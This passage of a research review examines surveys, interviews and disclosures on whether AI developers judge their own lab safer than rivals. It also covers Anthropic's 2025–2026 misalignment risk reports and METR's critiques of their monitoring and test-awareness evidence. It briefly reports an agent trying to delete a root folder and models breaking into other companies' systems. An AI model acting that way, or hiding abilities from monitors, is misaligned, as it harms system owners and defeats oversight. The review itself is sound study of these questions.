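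The 10% median for loss of control is odd because the median for extinction from AI by any route was 5%, and a single route cannot be more likely than all routes combined. Respondents were assigned questions at random, so the groups should have held similar beliefs, and the wording probably explains the difference. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The 2022 survey produced the same two medians.

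A difference of this size could easily distort a comparison between labs. If all the risk comes from five equally risky, independent labs, a field-wide risk of 5% means about 1.0% per lab, and 10% means about 2.1%. So if a survey's question about a typical lab mentioned loss of control but its question about the respondent's own lab did not, the answers could differ by about one percentage point even among people who saw no difference between the labs.

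The format of the answer can matter far more. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, the graduates who gave the very low estimates had first seen examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents typed 5% when they meant a tiny fraction of a percent, since 0% or 1% would have been the natural choice. This is a fair reply for the field-wide figure but less reassuring for own-lab estimates, many of which might be close to zero.

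Other researchers objected to the survey's questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part after reading the questions. He complained that some of them told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. The question about extremely bad outcomes does include this assumption, but the three extinction questions do not, and they produced medians at least as high. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, objected that the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. His objection applies to all the questions, so two people who both answered 5% may have had quite different events in mind.

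Dietterich's refusal also shows how a survey can lose sceptics. AI Impacts replies that only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and that 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. The median answer was also 5% among researchers who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so an excess of worried volunteers cannot have produced that figure. The median was 9% among those who had thought about the subject a lot. These figures don't show how the 85% of invited researchers who didn't take part would have answered.

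AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon". The 2023 figures are therefore a baseline from before the models researchers use today.

### Asking what worries researchers most

For a University College London survey, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers an open question in June and July 2024: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* reports that, in sharp contrast to the impression given by other surveys, only 3.4% of the 3,718 who wrote an answer named existential risk. Larger shares named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

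The two results are compatible. Suppose a researcher thinks that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and is certain that it is already spreading false information. She could truthfully name false information as her main worry, and the London survey would not record her 5% estimate. If a warning raised that estimate to 20%, she might still give the same answer. Although an open question can show what is on researchers' minds, it cannot show whether a warning has changed their estimate of risk from the field.

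Every worry also looks small because the London team sorted the answers into 51 categories, the largest of which held only about a tenth of them. Alignment and control (4.0% of answers), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) each had a category separate from existential risk. Adding these to existential risk gives 12%, although the true share of respondents is probably a little lower, because one answer could belong to as many as three categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories, and notes that more people worried about control or alignment than about existential risk by name.

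The two surveys had similar results where their questions were similar. Grace and colleagues showed 1,345 of their respondents a list of possible problems over the next 30 years and asked how much concern each deserved. False information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. AI that helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, tied for third at 73%. The contrast between "5% chance of extinction" and "only 3% worry about extinction" therefore seems to come mostly from differences in the questions rather than in the respondents.

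Each team has criticised the other's method. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. Grace and colleagues agree that AI researchers are not unusually good at forecasting. But AI Impacts argues that even unreliable guesses are useful, because people had often claimed that nobody working in AI worried about existential risk, and because policymakers have to act on somebody's guesses.

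AI Impacts in turn criticises the London survey for its low response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people, without offering payment, and report a 7.6% response rate, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The final analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. Because 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, the survey provides little evidence about frontier labs.

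Estimates of risk depend as much on the size of the harm as on the type of question. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Their median was 62%, while the median for "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, was 70%. Fifty deaths is a far lower threshold than extinction, so these figures don't show that experts have become twelve times as worried since 2023. A similar threshold and deadline would suit a survey of lab staff, because everyone would be estimating the same event and could eventually find out whether it had happened.

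### Blaming the people who use AI

Nearly a quarter of the answers to the London survey's open question concerned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that these answers present the technology and its creators as neutral and place the problem in how other people use it. A developer who thinks this way can easily rate the risk from the field as high and the risk from their own lab as low, because the harm seems to begin after the model is released.

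Criminals who misuse AI have to use somebody's model. If a lab's model helped a group make a biological weapon, that harm would belong in the lab's estimate of its own risk, whoever was to blame. Survey designers would have to tell staff whether to count misuse, or some would include it and others would leave it out. Two-thirds of respondents in London agreed that people who create AI systems should bear responsibility for the systems' effects in the world.

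O'Donovan and colleagues also draw on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's (1998) argument that the people closest to a technology tend to be more uncertain about it than people one step away, who see the results but not the difficulties behind them. If that holds in AI, engineers should doubt their own lab's model more than a rival's, which they know only from its published results. That would count against the claim that developers rate their own lab as safer. O'Donovan and colleagues think their findings support MacKenzie's argument, but their evidence is mainly the variety of researchers' worries. To test it, they would need to compare the doubts of people who built a system with those of researchers elsewhere who had only used it.

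### Personal benefit and trust in companies

The main findings of these surveys include no estimate of the risk from a respondent's own employer. In one question, AI Impacts asked what speed of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, and told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally. That assumption makes sense for a question about the field, but it meant that respondents could not say they wanted every lab except their own to slow down.

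In the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last for machines to take over completely. Computer and mathematical jobs, the respondents' own kind of work, were the most common type of answer, with 91 responses, ahead of jobs in the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. AI researchers may have been exempting people like themselves from a change they expected to reach everyone else. They may also have known the difficulties of their own work better than those of nursing, which could produce the same answer without any wish to feel safe.

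McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States between August and October 2024 for the Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. The experts had all written papers for or presented at one or more of 21 AI conferences. Of these, 76% said AI would benefit them personally and 15% said it would harm them. Among 5,410 members of the public, 24% expected to benefit and 43% expected to be harmed.

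Experts were also more hopeful about AI's effect on the country, but by a smaller margin. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 20 percentage points fewer than expected to benefit themselves. The two questions were worded differently, so the comparison is rough, and the difference need not reflect bias. People with AI skills were in demand and could reasonably expect to gain more from AI than the average American. Expecting to benefit also doesn't mean thinking one's employer is safe, since an engineer could expect a large salary from a company she considers dangerous.

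Pew's question about companies comes closer to the claim. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Company staff may trust companies more because they have seen the companies' precautions, because people who distrust companies avoid working for them, or because they are loyal. The question was about US companies in general, so some of the 39% may have made an exception for their own employer. Pew could have found out how many by also asking about confidence in respondents' own employers.

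Industry researchers do not seem to give lower estimates of catastrophic risk than academics do. Grace and colleagues found a median estimate of 5% for extinction in both groups, and Karanam reports that existential risk was the main worry of a similar share of each. In the London survey, people at firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI, but they weren't asked whether they meant worries about extinction. Together with Pew's result, these findings loosely resemble the pattern in the claim, since industry researchers accept as much risk from the field as academics do and have more confidence in companies. However, the evidence comes from different people in different surveys, and many companies that employ AI researchers do not train frontier models.

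*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an older survey that asked researchers about companies by name. In September and October 2019, 524 researchers, 17% of those contacted, answered at least some of the questions. They rated how much they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Among the technology companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored relatively well, and Facebook scored lowest of the American ones. Independent scientific organisations scored above 2, higher than any company.

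These ratings could have been used to test the claim. If Google's staff trusted Google more than researchers elsewhere did, and more than they trusted Microsoft, that would be something like the gap between how people rate a typical lab and how they rate their own. Zhang and colleagues recorded each respondent's type of workplace and compared trust by the country where people had studied. For example, people who had been undergraduates in China trusted both Chinese and Western technology companies more than those who had been undergraduates in the United States.

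A comparison by employer would have needed many more respondents, because each one rated only five organisations, chosen at random from a long list. If the list had 20 names and 40 respondents worked at Google, only about ten of them would have rated Google, and fewer than three would have rated both Google and Microsoft. A future survey could avoid this problem by asking everyone about their own employer and one named rival.

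Zhang and colleagues asked one question about respondents' own organisations, but it was about what they would do, not how much risk they saw. If their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly, while 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on such weapons. Quitting a job is a much bigger sacrifice than disapproving of someone else's work, so the difference is no sign of a double standard. But it does suggest that many lab staff could come to see their own lab as dangerous without doing anything outsiders would notice.

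### Whether arguments change researchers' estimates

The claim about developers assumes that warnings raise their estimates of field-wide risk. Testing this requires measuring what researchers believe before and after they encounter an argument. Asking them afterwards whether it changed their minds gives much weaker evidence, because they may misremember what they used to think or want to seem open-minded.

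In 2022, Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers and asked for their reactions to standard arguments for existential risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that the machine-learning researchers interviewed preferred technical material by people in their own field to more philosophical writing. This finding is useful for holding researchers' attention, but it doesn't show that technical material changes their risk estimates more, since people can enjoy an article without changing their minds.

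Field turned the objections in 42 of those interviews into nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", and tested whether reading could change people's views of them. Of about 1,090 people emailed, 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Participants rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, read a short passage and then rated the statements again.

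Each person read one of four randomly assigned passages. One, by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, was about the difficulty of making machines do what people want. Another was Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies in general, and a third was Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The fourth, the control, was a *Wired* news article about preventing malicious use of AI that did not mention extinction.

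Agreement moved slightly towards concern after the readings, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Readers of the most dramatic passage responded much like readers of the news article. Russell's passage was rated the most convincing, but the before-and-after answers showed no clear sign that it had changed more minds than the others.

The experiment could have missed a worthwhile effect because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. If Russell's passage had made seven of its 22 readers more concerned and the *Wired* article only two of its 22, a researcher still could not safely conclude that Russell's passage was more persuasive. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time even if the two were equally persuasive. Field's result rules out a dramatic change of opinion among these readers, but not a modest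 one.

Among the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. This is the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. A third were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, and the causation may run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

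The statements also measured agreement rather than estimates of probability. 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. The shares total 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Someone who thinks the risk is 2% and that most commentators put it at 20% could consistently hold both views. None of the nine statements mentioned the respondent's employer, so the experiment could not have shown a reader becoming more worried about AI but not about their own lab.

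Familiarity with the arguments seems to make people harder to persuade. At the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied, none of the self-described experts raised their estimates of the risk, compared with 22% of attendees who knew a great deal about the subject and 60% of those who knew a little. The groups had started with similar estimates, so that isn't just because the experts were already more worried. The talk also left attendees more confident in their answers overall, including some whose estimates hadn't changed.

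The Harvard experts knew the arguments about extinction, whereas most of Field's respondents knew machine learning but had barely encountered those arguments. Field's respondents therefore had more room to change their views, but the passage they read hardly changed them. A short passage may be less persuasive than an hour-long talk in person, and Field's respondents had not chosen to attend a talk about extinction. Some of the Harvard audience may also have felt pressure to report more worry after the talk, and Kestin and Soares had no comparison group that heard a different talk.

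The AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023 give a rough idea of the effect of much greater exposure to warnings. Between the two surveys, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4, and many people signed two public statements about the dangers of AI. The date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. But their estimates of extinction risk barely changed. With one wording of the question, the median stayed at 5% and the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%. With the other, the median stayed at 10% and the mean went from 20.5% to 19.4%. For the broader question about extremely bad outcomes, the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

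The two surveys did not measure the same people before and after a warning. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, only 149 people answered the main extinction question in 2022, and a median can stay at 5% while many people change their answers. Some researchers may have raised their estimates because the technology was arriving sooner, and others may have lowered theirs after using it. Even so, the steady median is some evidence against the claim, which implies that warnings will raise field-wide estimates.

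If a lab employee hears a warning and doesn't change her risk estimate for either her own lab or a typical lab, she may have found the warning unconvincing or already known what it said. She would be treating her own lab like the rest of the field. Researchers studying lab staff would therefore need to use a warning strong enough to raise staff estimates for a typical lab, and confirm that it had, before treating an unchanged own-lab estimate as a possible sign of bias.

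## How developers judge the products they build

Surveys of AI researchers rarely cover the systems that respondents build. Other research teams have interviewed developers about their own products, read the documents developers publish with their models, and counted the risks that companies acknowledge in public. Their findings give a good idea of which dangers developers notice. But these teams did not ask developers to compare their product with a rival's, so a developer who leaves out a danger may have overlooked it in everyone's products, not just their own.

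Suppose every image generator has a 5% chance of helping criminals commit a major fraud next year. Ana builds one and has never thought about fraud, so she puts the risk of serious harm from her product at 1% and would say the same for a typical rival. Ben has thought about fraud and says 5% for a typical rival, but 1% for his own product because he trusts its filters. Ana and Ben underestimate the risk from their own products equally, but only Ben rates his as safer than others.

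A developer who overlooks a risk can also give the answers that the claim about warnings predicts. If Ana reads that AI images are driving a wave of fraud, she may blame the criminals and raise her field-wide estimate, but keep her estimate at 1% for both her own product and any single rival. She would seem to be favouring her employer unless a researcher also asked her about a rival.

### What developers of AI agents saw and missed

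For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who were building AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Before the interview, each developer read a list of eight principles, such as fairness and accountability, and chose the three that most concerned them for their product. In the interview, they ranked five risks and diagrammed the causes and consequences of one that their team had tried to reduce.

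The developers mostly saw risks that could stop the product working or put customers off. Nineteen mentioned inaccurate output, which is worse in an agent because an early mistake can spoil every later step. Sixteen mentioned actions that are hard to explain or trace, 14 mentioned leaks of confidential or personal information, and ten mentioned attacks on the tools and data the agent uses. One developer's agent had alarmed the cybersecurity team by "trying to find and delete root folder".

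Lee and colleagues conclude that developers paid less attention to job losses and privacy, which are among the public's main worries about AI. This seems right about jobs, since only three of the 35 developers chose the principle that covers them, although some others may have been concerned about jobs but left that principle out because they could choose only three. The conclusion is less clear for privacy. Eighteen developers chose "privacy protection and security", but they seem to have worried mainly about leaks of company and customer data. Lee and colleagues accept that the developers may have known about these wider harms, and suggest that the usual ways of identifying risks focus on the product and give developers few chances to raise anything else.

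Developers often made their agents less independent to reduce the risks they saw. Fifteen limited the agent to more predictable actions or responses, and seven required a person to confirm or revise what it did. Fourteen added checks on its work, sometimes by a second AI model. Seventeen worried that the safeguards were inconsistent, often because they relied on the same kind of AI as the agent, and one called the team's own disclaimer "a crappy solution". These criticisms don't fit the idea that people who build safeguards overrate them, although Lee and colleagues recruited developers who had experience dealing with risks and may be unusually alert to them.

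Some developers were more confident. One gave a low ranking to the risk of an agent making faulty requests to its tools, because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models". This resembles the link between perceived control and optimism in the security research, but the developer didn't claim to be safer than competitors, who can use larger models too.

Fifteen developers said they had limited responsibility for some risks, because another team had built the component or because the problem seemed to fall outside their job. One, a self-described "tech guy", said regulatory concerns were the organisation's responsibility. Another would blame the office worker if the agent worked badly, while a third thought it wrong to fire an employee for an agent's mistake. If developers count only the risks they feel responsible for, their estimates for their own lab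 will leave out dangers that arise between teams. Their estimates for a typical lab might also omit these dangers, or might include them because an outsider sees a rival as a single company.

The study shows which risks developers noticed and prioritized, but not whether they thought their agents were safer than other companies', because the interviewers' prepared questions did not mention competitors' products.

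### Harms in other people's use

A developer can test a model for errors before releasing it, but can't watch everything people do with it afterwards. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, looked for this difference in model cards, the documents that describe a model's uses and limitations. They collected about 461,000 cards from Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share models, and compared the risks listed there with those in a collection of researchers' risk lists and a database of incidents drawn mostly from news reports.

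Developers wrote mainly about bias and toxic content (44% of the risks they mentioned) and technical failures and limitations (37%). Both are serious concerns, making up 27% and 24% of recorded incidents. In the other categories, the share of risks developers mentioned differs much more from the share of recorded incidents.

| Type of harm | Share of risks in model cards | Share of risks in researchers' lists | Share of recorded incidents |
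|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Malicious use is the risk developers most clearly overlook. In one model card, the developer warned that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces", which make fake videos convincing, but did not describe how a criminal might use them. In one recorded incident, fraudsters used such videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. A developer who fails to foresee such a scam would probably also fail to foresee it for a rival's video model, since both scams would depend on strangers' decisions. Some developers even acknowledge that their models share problems with competitors' models, including one who wrote that a model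 "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models".

The percentages are a rough guide to what developers think. If a card lists five risks and one is misuse, misuse makes up 20% of the list. If the developer then adds five technical faults, misuse falls to 10% of the list, although the developer is no less worried about it. Rao and colleagues also counted copied text each time it appeared, so one widely copied paragraph could have a large effect on the totals. Reporters are more likely to cover a deepfake scam than a model that handles long texts badly, which may exaggerate the share of incidents due to misuse.

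Missing information about risk is even harder to interpret. Only 14% of the cards had a section related to risk, and about 85% of those sections gave no real information, usually because the developer had left the template unfilled. An empty section could mean that the developer thought the model was safe, was in a hurry, or assumed that readers would consult the base model's card.

Developers do recognise misuse when asked about it. In *We are not Future-ready*, Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe between June and August 2024 and asked them to rank five kinds of privacy risk by urgency. Misuse came first with an average position of 2.72, just ahead of poor data management at 2.76. The developers agreed little, producing 23 different rankings, and some were thinking of wider harms such as political disinformation as well as privacy.

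The model cards and interviews together suggest that developers who know about misuse in general may not think of it when they describe their own model. This would resemble worrying a lot about the field but little about one's own product. But the two studies covered different people. The interviewers also put misuse on the list, whereas developers writing model cards had to think of it themselves. A fairer test would be to give the same developers the same list twice, once for their own model and once for a named rival's.

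Some of the European developers judged risk by comparing settings. One expected many attacks on public AI systems but said that "for more controlled environments, it's not a big issue". Fewer strangers can reach a controlled system, so this could be a sound reason for rating it as safer. Another was pessimistic about everyone, saying "We are not future-ready. I don't know if anyone is future-ready".

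Klymenko and colleagues asked participants which risks current methods could handle in general, then asked about their own readiness to handle them. These questions come close to measuring the gap between how developers judge the field and how they judge their own work, but the study does not report how the two answers compared. Readiness also differs from risk, since a developer with few protections may face little privacy risk if their product holds no personal data.

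Most of the developers knew of many ways to protect privacy, but few reported using the more advanced ones. When asked who was ultimately responsible for privacy, nine named governments and regulators, eight named the companies that provide AI, and four named users. A developer who leaves privacy to regulators may do little to protect it, even if she doesn't think her own product is safer than others.

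### Exempting one's own kind of project

Developers sometimes accept that AI has caused harm elsewhere but see no connection with their own work. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed meetings at a technology organisation that was trying to introduce "responsible AI" practices, such as checking systems for unfair treatment. One data scientist they asked about possible concerns immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". The researchers suspect that news coverage had led staff to associate such concerns with race and gender, and so to dismiss them for projects that didn't obviously involve either.

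In a later experiment, a participant who worked on code generation mentioned the well-known problem of racial bias in software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, then said, "But that has nothing to do with code generation." This remark comes closest, among the evidence from developers, to supporting the claim that warnings change people's view of AI in general but not of their own systems.

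Even so, the participant compared code generation with prison software, not with other code generators. Suppose this person put the risk of serious social harm at 10% for prison software and 1% for any code generator, including their own. They would then be rating their own product as no safer than a typical rival. Staff at frontier labs are less able to exempt their own product by pointing to its type, because their main competitors build the same kind of system.

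The experiment tested whether stories could make such people reconsider. Most of the 29 practitioners who took part were not already advocates of responsible AI. Each first listed possible harms from their own project without help, then read two AI-generated stories and considered a different kind of unfairness. Some read plain stories, while others read what Nahar and colleagues call "sticky" stories, designed to be surprising, severe and full of concrete detail. In one example, a system for scheduling repairs neglects a lift because only one disabled employee uses it.

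Readers of the sticky stories spent an average of 16.6 minutes on the second task, up from 5.4 on the first, while readers of the plain stories spent 8.3 minutes, up from 7.5. The sticky stories also led people to list more new categories of harm, 1.38 on average compared with 0.31. Relevance alone doesn't explain the difference, since in a separate check of stories about 15 AI applications, 98% of the plain stories counted as relevant to the application, compared with 89% of the sticky ones.

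The code-generation specialist first called a story "very implausible" but then agreed that a model could work worse on code written by people who don't use English, a risk the specialist had overlooked until someone described it. The story was about the specialist's own system, so it did not test whether the specialist believed rival code generators were worse.

The results do not show how much anyone's risk estimate changed. Participants could have listed a harm because they had just read about it, while still thinking it extremely unlikely. They were also thinking aloud in front of a researcher, which may have encouraged them to take the stories seriously. Two months later, six readers of sticky stories answered a follow-up survey, and several described changes such as stricter checks on training data. Only three readers of plain stories replied, too few for a useful comparison.

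A warning may change developers' estimates of their own lab's risk only if it describes how their own system could cause the harm, as Tyler and Cook's differential impact hypothesis would suggest.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

Companies may also leave risks out of their public documents. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched 539 documents, including annual reports and AI policies, from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for statements recognising any of 24 AI risks. Among the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none. The researchers estimated that 62% of the 1,000 largest acknowledged none (95% confidence interval: 54% to 70%).

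Thirteen of the 100 largest companies, including Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, develop general-purpose AI. On average they acknowledged 8.1 of the 24 risks. Eleven of the 13 (85%) acknowledged discrimination, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment. Developers were still more likely than other companies to acknowledge misalignment, since none of the other 87 did.

The figures for these 13 have no sampling error because Saeri and colleagues included every company in the top 100. Their estimate for general-purpose developers among the largest 1,000 companies is 5.7 risks, but this is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.4 to 9.0. The random sample of smaller companies contained only two such developers. Each counted as nine companies in the average, so together they made up 18 of its 31 units of weight. The published figures imply that these two acknowledged about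 four risks each.

A company can know about a risk and manage it without mentioning it in public, or mention it and do nothing. An acknowledgement also may not be about the company's own products. One passage from the chipmaker Intel counted as acknowledging the risk of discrimination because Intel wrote that generative AI models could amplify biases in their training data. This describes the technology in general, and Intel could have written it whether or not it thought its own products were safer than its competitors'. Similarly, a company that warns about AI-enabled fraud may be thinking of itself as a possible victim.

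Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that experts considered them most responsible for addressing. None of the 100 largest acknowledged "competitive dynamics", the risk that developers race to release AI at the expense of safety. Nor did any of them use these documents to present itself as careful and its rivals as racing recklessly. That is only weak evidence about what their staff believe, because lawyers may discourage a company from criticising competitors or mentioning its own part in a race.

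The sample also omits OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed when the researchers drew it up, and it excludes model cards, where a developer might well describe a particular model's misalignment. The frontier labs' own risk reports are therefore a better source on what they say about this danger.

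## What frontier labs and their staff said about their own safety in 2026

Frontier labs justify building a technology they think could be catastrophic by arguing that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company takes part. They say that if careful developers drop out, less careful ones will build the same technology first, with weaker safeguards. By staying at the front, careful developers can find the dangers early, show competitors that precautions are practical, and advise governments from experience. On this view, a worried researcher can do more good inside a careful lab than outside it.

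In October 2026, Amodei defended Anthropic in a public reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei called Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which one company can raise the standard for the whole industry by showing how to build AI responsibly. He said this works much better if that company is "at the frontier". He also listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, such as supporting state AI laws when regulation was unpopular and putting strong biological safeguards on its models. Calvin's own list included an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which Amodei agreed the company could have handled better.

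In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a similar account of his company. He explains that OpenAI sought far more computing power than it had first planned because it believed this was the only way to be at the frontier and influence the effects of advanced AI. He thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is defence, because powerful, well-aligned AI could secure computer systems, stop rogue agents and invent new protections against other people's AI. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

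These arguments depend on different assumptions about rivals. Anyone who says that a less careful company would otherwise take the lead must believe that their own lab is safer than that company. Amodei's argument about raising standards depends on a weaker assumption, since competitors that are already nearly as careful could still copy a good idea. Pachocki's argument about defence would hold even if every frontier lab were equally safe, because the attackers might be criminals or hostile governments, but it requires OpenAI's models to be safe enough to trust with defence.

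Even a lab that is safer than its rivals can increase the overall risk by competing. Suppose that without a careful lab in the race, a rival builds very powerful AI first, with an 8% risk of catastrophe. If the careful lab competes, both labs hurry and test less, so the risk is 7% if the careful lab wins and 10% if the rival wins. If they are equally likely to win, the overall risk rises to 8.5%. The careful lab reduces the risk only if its chance of winning is more than two-thirds.

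The argument also affects how staff might respond to a warning. Suppose an engineer puts the risk from a typical lab at 4% and the risk from her own at 2%, and a warning leads her to double both estimates. Her lab now seems safer than a typical one by four percentage points instead of two. Although she took the warning seriously and applied it equally to her own lab, she now has more reason to want her lab to win and to carry on with the work.

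### Pausing alone or together

Companies have used the same reasoning when discussing whether to slow down. The *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all expressed support for the option of a pause. But their proposals would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, and no company promised to pause first. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds, and some cited what competitors might do.

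A company can refuse to pause alone without thinking that its rivals are more dangerous. If five labs each carry an independent 3% risk and one stops, the field-wide risk falls from about 14% to 11.5%, provided the other four carry on as before. But if they rush to win the paused lab's customers and their risk rises to 4% each, the field-wide risk becomes about 15%, slightly higher than before the pause.

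The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has also argued that the country can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A developer who accepts this may compare their lab with a Chinese company they know only from the news, and people rate themselves most favourably in such distant comparisons.

### Anthropic's assessment of its own models

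*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded in October 2025 that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models Anthropic had deployed by that summer would cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. In February 2026, the company still called the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings very low. In August it raised the rating to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

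A lab raised its published estimate of its own risk from "very low" to "low", which is evidence against the claim about developers. The size of the increase is unclear. If "very low" means 0.1% and "low" means 1%, the estimate rose tenfold, but if they mean 1% and 2%, it doubled. A company's official rating also doesn't show what most of its employees think. The assessment covered the period to July 15, before Anthropic reported that its models had broken into other companies' systems, so those incidents may not have influenced the change.

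The *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly, and that the expected harm from their known faults is low. A severe hidden fault that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely, it says, partly because Anthropic has not found one in earlier models. If faults remain, it argues, safeguards such as monitoring are likely to prevent most catastrophic outcomes. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert abilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. It also acknowledges that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger, which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide.

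METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

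If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because they are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a competitor with equally capable models can make the same claim. An Anthropic employee could use this argument to defend a low estimate of Anthropic's risk, but not a lower estimate for Anthropic than for OpenAI. The argument will also stop applying as the models become more capable, whereas good safeguards might improve with them.

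In May, METR (2026) had already accepted one of Anthropic's conclusions while criticising the evidence for it. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on whether AI could automate research and development. Anthropic called the risk of a resulting catastrophe very low, partly because of a survey of how its staff used the models. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since, including METR's own tests of the model.

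In its May review, METR judged that Anthropic's rating was probably accurate but that its report did not justify it. A critic could call this unrealistic optimism, since the term covers risk ratings lower than the evidence supports. But METR was judging only the evidence in that report, and Anthropic's staff may have had other reasons for confidence that they did not write down.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar verdict on the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A mistake about the threshold could matter even when the risk is low, because an early warning is useful only if the company notices it early.

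### How independent the reviews were

Outside reviewers depend on what a company shows them. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check how it reached them.

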